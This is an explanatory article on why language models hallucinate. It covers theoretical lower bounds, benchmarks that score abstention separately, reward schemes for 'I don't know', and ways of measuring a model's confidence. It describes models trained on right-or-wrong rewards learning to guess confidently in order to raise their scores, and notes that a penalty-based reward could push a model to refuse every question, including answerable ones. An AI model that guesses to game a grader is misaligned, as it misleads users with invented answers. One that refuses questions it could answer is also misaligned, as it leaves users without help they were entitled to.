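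The last two terms are tiny if $n$ is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. This holds for lunches, because people, dates, foods and restaurants combine in so many ways. But for birthdays $r$ is 1/364, so at 99% confidence ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) the third term is about 0.82. The bound is then useful only if more than 82% of birthday mentions are singletons. The 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues largely removes this weakness.

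Kalai and Vempala also showed that this lower bound can't be much higher and still hold for every calibrated model. They described an algorithm, useless as a chatbot, that memorises all the facts in the training text and generates unseen statements at a rate equal to the singleton rate. With high probability the algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

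By this reasoning, models should rarely invent references to academic papers. A paper usually appears in several indexes, on its authors' web pages and in other bibliographies, so few papers would be singletons. Yet about a fifth of the references ChatGPT gave the Deakin researchers were to works that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every reference, since their weights also hold many other kinds of information. If so, the singleton rate will underestimate how often models invent references.

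### From judging answers to producing them

Kalai and colleagues reached a stronger version of the bound by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging them, so a model that judges badly will also produce errors.

They call the judging task Is-It-Valid. A coin toss decides where each test statement comes from. If it lands heads, the statement comes from the same source as the training text, which contains only true statements. If it lands tails, someone picks a false statement at random from all the plausible ones. The language model serves as the judge. If it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, this counts as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". For any base model, meaning a model after pretraining alone,

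$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that it misjudges.
- $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of false but plausible ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of statements in them, and the threshold is $1/|E|$.
- $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output is above the threshold and how often the training distribution is.

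The proof deals separately with the statements above and below the threshold.

1. Above the threshold, the model's misjudgements are false statements that it accepts. The test presents any given false statement with probability $1/(2|E|)$, while the model generates each accepted one with a probability greater than $1/|E|$. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
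2. Below the threshold, its misjudgements are true statements that it rejects. Half of the test comes from the training distribution, which contains only true statements. Twice this part of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is therefore the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold.
3. The share of the model's own output below the threshold differs from this by only $\delta$. Little of that output can be true, because there are at most $|V|$ true statements there and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest is false.
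4. Adding the results for the two sides gives the inequality.

For a single person whose birthday the model has not learnt, there is one true statement and 364 false ones. If the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, each falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

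Now suppose the model puts all its probability on one wrong date. Then $\delta$ rises to 1 and the bound falls to 0, but the model is wrong every time. Miscalibration can therefore lower the bound without making the model more accurate.

Users normally ask a model questions, so Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to include them. For each question $c$, $V_c$ is the set of valid responses and $E_c$ the set of wrong ones, and the inequality becomes

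$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

The threshold is now 1 divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. Because "I don't know" counts as valid, a question about a birthday has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones. The middle term is therefore only about 0.5%.

The bound is informative only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after pretraining, which adjusts a model to predict its training text better. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability as a group, multiplying their probabilities by one factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would improve its predictions. Training should find such a simple improvement. This argument gives a reason to expect a small $\delta$ but doesn't measure it. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4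 offer some support, but they cover multiple-choice answers, and Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration.

The inequality also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. V3 was worse at the task, even though counting letters follows a rule and doesn't require having seen the answer in training text.

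### The singleton rate as a limit on accuracy

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible ones and independently of all other answers. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

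Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by $N$. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.

The proof relies on a model's output not depending on answers that were never in its training text. We can therefore imagine that someone picks the missing people's birthdays only after training has ended. Whatever probabilities the model has by then, it will on average classify birthdays proposed for these people as right or wrong no better than a coin toss would. This makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ at least half the missing mass, apart from chance variation. Doubling this bound gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

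With the ten birthday mentions, the third term is more than 15, so the bound is meaningless, although the Good-Turing estimate is still 3/10. With a billion mentions, the term is only about 0.005. If 20% of those mentions were singletons, a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong.

That figure applies when people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. Users who ask mainly about obscure researchers should expect a higher error rate. Even an exact error rate would not show which answers the model invented.

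The assumption that all answers are equally likely is too strong for places of death. If a model could use names and nationalities to guess correctly for one person in five, it would be wrong about only four-fifths of the people whose deaths were missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with a mild pattern like this. They add that real documents each contain many facts, which might lower the minimum error rate.

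### Tests on small models

Introducing a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala described it as entirely theoretical. Miao and Kearns (2025) reported the first experiments on the earlier bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper before it was published in February 2026.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. The researchers varied how often the statements recurred. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

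They then trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies. Each biography included a name, date of birth, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on fewer singletons hallucinated less and learnt faster.

Since miscalibration lowers the bound, Miao and Kearns also tried to cause it deliberately. In one run, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each during the last stage of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They think the repetition made the model more likely to generate facts it had learnt well and less likely to generate doubtful ones. However, the model's accuracy on direct prompts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

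It isn't clear whether this would help with chatbots. GPT-2 uses the same general kind of network as most chatbots, and late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, although repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10%. The strength of the relationship also varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns did not try to predict exact error rates from the singleton rate.

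### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Others have argued that it is. *Scientific American* published a 2024 article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". That year, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used the theory of computation to argue that no language model can give the right output for every possible input.

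Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would leave most questions unanswered. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether abstaining counts as a failure. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but argue that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain.

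The theorems don't rule out a model that makes no errors on birthdays it hasn't learnt because it responds "I don't know" to every question about them. Such a model would have a large $\delta$, because that answer to such questions is rare in ordinary text. Post-training can make a model differ from ordinary text in this way. A model can also search the web for a birthday that is missing from its weights, but if the search finds nothing, the model still has to guess or abstain.

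A miscalibrated model can still hallucinate, as did the model that put all its probability on one wrong date. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identified the property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They call it innovation, the probability that the model gives to statements that were not in its training text. A calibrated model innovates if the missing mass is large enough, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not. Conversely, any model that hallucinates must be innovating, because the training text in this setting contains only true statements.

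Without the assumption that unseen facts have the same expected frequency, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's new bounds don't weaken in this way. More text can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but it won't eliminate errors if the model keeps generating statements that aren't in the text.

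These results still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learnt the rules can produce a correct sum nobody has written down. The setting also has no questions, and it treats a statement as true if it could appear in the source of the training text, so the training text contains no errors. Das and Srivastava call both of these significant simplifications. They expect their conclusions to hold, and perhaps become stronger, in more realistic settings, but that seems doubtful for systematic facts such as sums.

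Other theorists have studied what a model must give up to avoid errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually generate new examples that are all valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas later found that, for many languages, an algorithm that avoids invalid output does not produce the full range of valid examples. Similarly, a chatbot that abstains on obscure birthdays will sometimes withhold a date it would have got right.

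Developers could use post-training to make models abstain more often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests discourage this by rewarding guesses.

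## Benchmarks that separate wrong answers from "I don't know"

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, so answering "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about where people died. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%. But A gives a wrong answer to all 40 of the questions it doesn't get right, while B does so for only 10 of its 50.

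The two models might even store the same facts. If B had guessed on its 40 remaining questions and got 10 right, it would have gained 10 points of accuracy, named 30 more wrong towns, and ended up with the same results as A.

Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations.

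Developers try to raise these scores, and many use the same kind of right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning. If a model tries a question many times and names the right town once, training reinforces that lucky attempt, while "I don't know" is never rewarded. This plausibly explains why post-training leaves so many confident errors. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues support this explanation with the count of grading rules and an argument about incentives, but they don't report an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect on a model.

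### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to add an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and explains that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

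This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 50% likely to be right loses a full point. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which looks like a slip, since 2 is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

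The choice of threshold changes which of the two imaginary models comes out ahead:

| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

They tie at 0.25 because A's extra guesses are right one time in four. At 0.9 even B loses points, and answering "I don't know" to all 100 questions would have scored higher.

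Several Indian entrance exams and some hallucination tests penalize wrong answers, as did older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the model to be told the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise it can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. They also want thresholds added to the main benchmarks that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if hundreds of other benchmarks still rewarded guesses.

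A model is called behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Testers can check for this by repeating the questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage. The model still needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and models differ in how good their estimates are.

The proposal still simplifies a lot. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the user and the subject, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work out. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad. Turing died in Wilmslow, but a model that answers Macclesfield, a few miles away, loses as many points as one that answers Melbourne.

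### SimpleQA and its successors

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, was an early benchmark that recorded abstentions separately. Human annotators prepared its short factual questions, and a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that, without web browsing, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length before answering, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be using the reasoning to recognise what they didn't know.

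Reasoning alone doesn't make a model cautious, however. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two later reasoning models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher at any threshold above about 4%. At a threshold of 75%, both would finish far below zero, because even the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini is right on fewer than half of the questions it attempts.

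According to the same summary, some models score nearly 100% on SimpleQA. Those models presumably had web search, since these two scored far lower. A SimpleQA score means little unless the tester says whether the model could search.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. It filters and in some cases rewrites the original questions because they leaned towards particular topics and formats. It also improves the instructions for the grading model, and is meant to be run without tools. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, ahead of the newer GPT-5.

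Neither test shows whether a model failed to recall a fact or had never seen it. *FACTS Parametric*, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), helps distinguish the two. It includes only questions that interested many users, were hard for models, and have answers supported by Wikipedia, which models have very likely seen in training. A wrong answer on this test is therefore more likely to concern a fact that the model saw in training but could not recall. The model could also be repeating a false claim it picked up elsewhere.

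### How AA-Omniscience works

The benchmark with the most recent results comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences.

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It then removed or revised those that were too similar, too easy, ambiguous or dependent on the wording of one document. For example, it dropped a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 throughout may favour models from the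 same family. Most sources come from English-speaking countries, and every question is in English.

The models get no documents or tools. They are prompted to give just the answer, or to be clear that they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't specify how much better, so it is unclear whether a model that is 40% sure should answer. Kalai and colleagues want to fix this by stating a confidence threshold.

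A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the responses. Its instructions include an example about a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The farm was in Faulkner County, but the sample response puts it in Polk County, also in Arkansas, so the grader should mark it incorrect. An accurate response at the wrong level of detail counts as partially correct, so "Cheshire" would probably be a partially correct answer to the question of where Turing died.

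If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining responses, the main score, now called the net score, is

$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Model A would score 20 and model B would score 40.

Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

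$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, 100% for A and 20% for B. News reports sometimes confuse it with the share of all responses that are wrong. In April 2026, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* contrasted a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so the 86% applies only to the remaining 43%, and about 37% of all its responses were wrong.

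The rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learnt the answers to 10 of the questions it had declined, it would have 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 25%, although it made no new errors.

A model can do well on both measures by declining to answer. One that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. None of those models came close to this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. But in September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It can't have got many answers right, so it must have declined nearly all the other questions.

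### Scores from 2025 to autumn 2026

In the first results, from November 2025, only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to get more questions right but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right, but it scored above GPT-5 at its high setting because its hallucination rate was only 26%.

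The same contrast appeared in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33. By 5 September, GPT-6 Astra led the same version of the test with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that most models could answer, so most scores fell, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. As of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. None of the models could search the web.

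The published figures give a rough breakdown of each model's responses. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, and "neither" covers abstentions and partial answers.

| Model | Figures from | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025, v1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025, v1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
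| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026, v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Apr 2026, v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The last two rows are a real example of models A and B. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test. In every hundred questions, it gets about nine more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Carbon does better only if the threshold is above roughly a third. Someone who will check every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable.

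Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 out of 100, but it lost most of the missing points by declining to answer, and only about one response in twenty was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, which is fair only as a comment on how much they know. By Artificial Analysis' own measure, the model least likely to hallucinate is Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4% against Carbon's 11%, though the article's headline gives Carbon that distinction.

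Error rates on these tests don't carry over to everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, so a model that gets 22% of them wrong will do much better on questions like the one about Turing. It may do worse on questions about obscure people, because the program that generated the test questions selected facts that matter to professionals, which tend to be better documented than a minor botanist's place of death.

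Some of the change Kalai and colleagues asked for has happened. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gave AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in the company's main ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Of those 15 points, model A would earn 6 and model B 9. A model that never answered would earn 5, only one fewer than model A.

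### What web search changes

Search lets a model answer many questions by reading sources instead of recalling facts, which reduces errors but still leaves many. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built HalluHard, which tests models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both.

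On the research questions, search lowered Claude's rate of citing nonexistent works from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so Claude still often attached invented details to real papers. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

### Training models to abstain

Teaching a model more facts, the simplest approach to reducing hallucination, can increase it instead. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on new information could lower its hallucination rate at first and then raise it. Training a model to abstain rewards it for recognising a question it can't answer, whether or not it ever learns the answer.

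The penalty for wrong answers could be used directly in the reward for reinforcement learning, but its size would have to be chosen carefully. At a threshold of 0.75, a model like gpt-5-thinking-mini would lose points overall on SimpleQA, and the quickest way to stop the losses would be to train it to refuse every question, including the 22% it had been answering correctly.

Damani and colleagues tried a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, its average reward is -0.45 when it states 90% confidence and 0.04 when it states 20%. The average reward is highest when $q$ equals the true chance of being right. They reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards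 made calibration worse. The model still answers every question, but a developer can have the program show "I don't know" whenever $q$ is below a threshold.

Most of the evidence for commercial models comes from comparing successive releases. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis published figures in March 2026 that put accuracy at 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% of all responses to about 22%, while accuracy fell by one point. If nothing else had changed between the two models, only about one in eighteen of the answers that the newer model stopped giving would have been right.

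But other things had probably changed. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been trained to recall more facts than its predecessor, it could have refused many questions it was able to answer and still had nearly the same accuracy. The comparison between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini has the same weakness. The improvement may also be limited to certain tasks. In The Decoder's own fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro had.

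Gemini 4 Argon may lose more correct answers by abstaining. With a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score outside the top three, it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, at least nine points below Carbon. It may be able to answer fewer questions, or it may be declining some that it could get right. To find out, a tester would have to ask Argon the same questions without letting it abstain, then count how many of the previously refused ones it answered correctly. For model B, that count would be 10 out of 40. Some of those would be lucky guesses, so even this method would overstate how many of the refused answers the model could have recalled.

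Knowing more can make it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can safely say it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

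## Asking the model how sure it is

A model with some ability in Māori needs an estimate of its chance of being right to choose well between answering and abstaining. A tester can get that estimate from the answer's token probabilities, have the model label its answer true or false, or ask it for a percentage. The three estimates often disagree, and how useful they are depends heavily on the model and the questions.

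### Token probability, self-evaluation and stated confidence

Suppose a model answers "Wilmslow" when asked where Alan Turing died. If the first fragment of the name had a probability of 0.60, and the second had a probability of 0.99 given the first, the whole answer had a probability of about 0.59. Many companies don't show users these probabilities.

A figure of 0.59 doesn't have to mean that the model is unsure of the town. It might have given another 0.25 to "He died in Wilmslow" and 0.10 to "At his home in Wilmslow", so that the town had about 94% in all. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by adding up all the wordings that have the same meaning. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible response and $B(z)$ the answer it contains, the probability of answer $k$ is

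$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every wording, so they estimate the sum by sampling 50 responses.

Self-evaluation avoids the problem by limiting the model to two options. The tester puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model then gives to "(A)" is called P(True).

A user can get a *stated confidence* by asking something like "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" The model generates "95" the same way it generated "Wilmslow", without copying over the probability it gave the town. For an obscure researcher, a model might give its chosen town a probability of 0.15, give "(A)" 0.45, and still answer that it is 95% sure.

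In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, an article for the mathematics magazine Plus, Freiberger (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea. ChatGPT answered Malabo, with 99% confidence, and attributed the remaining doubt to the country's planned move to a new capital. Freiberger had assumed that the 99% came straight from the model's internal probabilities, but ChatGPT said it was a qualitative estimate. That reply is generated text too, so it is weak evidence of where the number came from, but it is consistent with how generation works.

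### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

Much of the later research on these signals goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). In it, researchers at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion weights, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can pick the best option by comparing them, but to reject them all it has to judge each on its own, which is closer to what answering an open question requires.

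The researchers then used P(True) on answers the models had generated themselves. Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and the answers the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A model tends to rate its own answers as plausible because it generates answers it considers likely.

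Kadavath and colleagues' other measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts from the question alone how often the model would be right. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to make this prediction. To get the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, they labelled the question "known" 20 times and "unknown" 10 times, so the ideal prediction was about 0.67. Asked "Where did this person die?", the trained model can estimate its chance of being right before it names a town.

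| Task | AUROC of P(IK), trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) worked well on trivia. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, it still ranked questions better than chance, but its estimates were often badly calibrated and mostly too low. P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a source text that addressed the question.

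Despite its name, P(IK) can be high when a model doesn't know the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking a model for any composite number up to 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) would be about 0.75 though it had recalled nothing. Similarly, P(IK) could be fairly high for a question about a Swedish botanist because "Stockholm" is often a good guess.

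P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model has learnt. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different texts. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known evidence that post-training can make token probability a less reliable signal. OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and compared the probability of each letter from A to D with how often that option was right. After pretraining, the two generally matched. After post-training, the average gap between them had grown from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The model only had to choose between four given options, so these figures are weak evidence of how reliable token probability is when a model has to come up with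 the answer itself.

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own post-trained model, and found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. If a model gives two options 99% and 1%, that setting lowers the 99% to about 86%. The order of the answers stays the same, so on two-option questions a higher temperature can improve calibration but not AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not correct.

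Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to open questions in more than 650 experiments on models with half a billion to about 70 billion weights. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even on SimpleQA, where they got many questions wrong. Post-trained models were typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on people's preferences between responses did not.

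Their explanation is similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining removes miscalibration that is easy to correct. To correct the probability of an answer across all its wordings, the model must have some internal estimate of its answer before it starts writing. It could plausibly have one for a person's place of death but not for the result of a long calculation. Consistent with this, base models became miscalibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step.

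In a talk that Freiberger attended, Nakkiran's coauthor Sinead Williamson said that language models are generally well calibrated. The results she and her colleagues published that month support this for the answer probabilities of base models, but they don't show that a chat assistant can be trusted when it says it is 99% sure.

### High confidence in invented subjects

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (March 2026), Mason and Anand made the much stronger claim that models report their highest confidence precisely when they are fabricating. They asked four open models, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC of the stated confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. At 0.30, a fabricated answer gets a higher stated confidence than a good one about 70% of the time. If this held everywhere, a user could do better than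 chance by trusting the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

Whether it holds elsewhere depends on the questions. Mason and Anand wrote 200, of which 100 have answers. Eighty of those are common facts, such as the capital of France, and 20 are facts that sound unlikely, such as the cubic shape of wombat droppings. They designed the other 100 to induce fabrication:

- 25 are about people or papers that don't exist.
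- 25 are about historical events that never happened.
- 25 ask for made-up references.
- 25 ask about the future, private matters or the impossible.

A typical item is a question about a syndrome with an invented name. The only good responses are to decline to answer or to point out that the syndrome doesn't exist.

The test therefore compares well-known facts with nonexistent subjects. It leaves out the errors people encounter most often, in which the model gets a fact about a real person wrong, such as their town. A question about an invented syndrome also presupposes that the syndrome exists, which encourages the model to answer as if it does. The result is a good reason to distrust a confident answer to a leading question, but it doesn't show that higher stated confidence goes with lower accuracy in ordinary use.

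Mason and Anand also don't make clear how they calculated the range. They give it in the abstract and introduction without a figure for each model, and their list of the signals they extracted from each response doesn't include stated confidence. For the signals they list, they calculated AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, not right from wrong responses. If they did the same for stated confidence, good behaviour could look like inversion. A model might sensibly be 80% sure that Turing died in Wilmslow and 95% sure that it has no record of an invented botanist, but the second response would count as high confidence on an unanswerable question. The introduction describes a comparison between correct answers and fabrications, which would avoid this problem.

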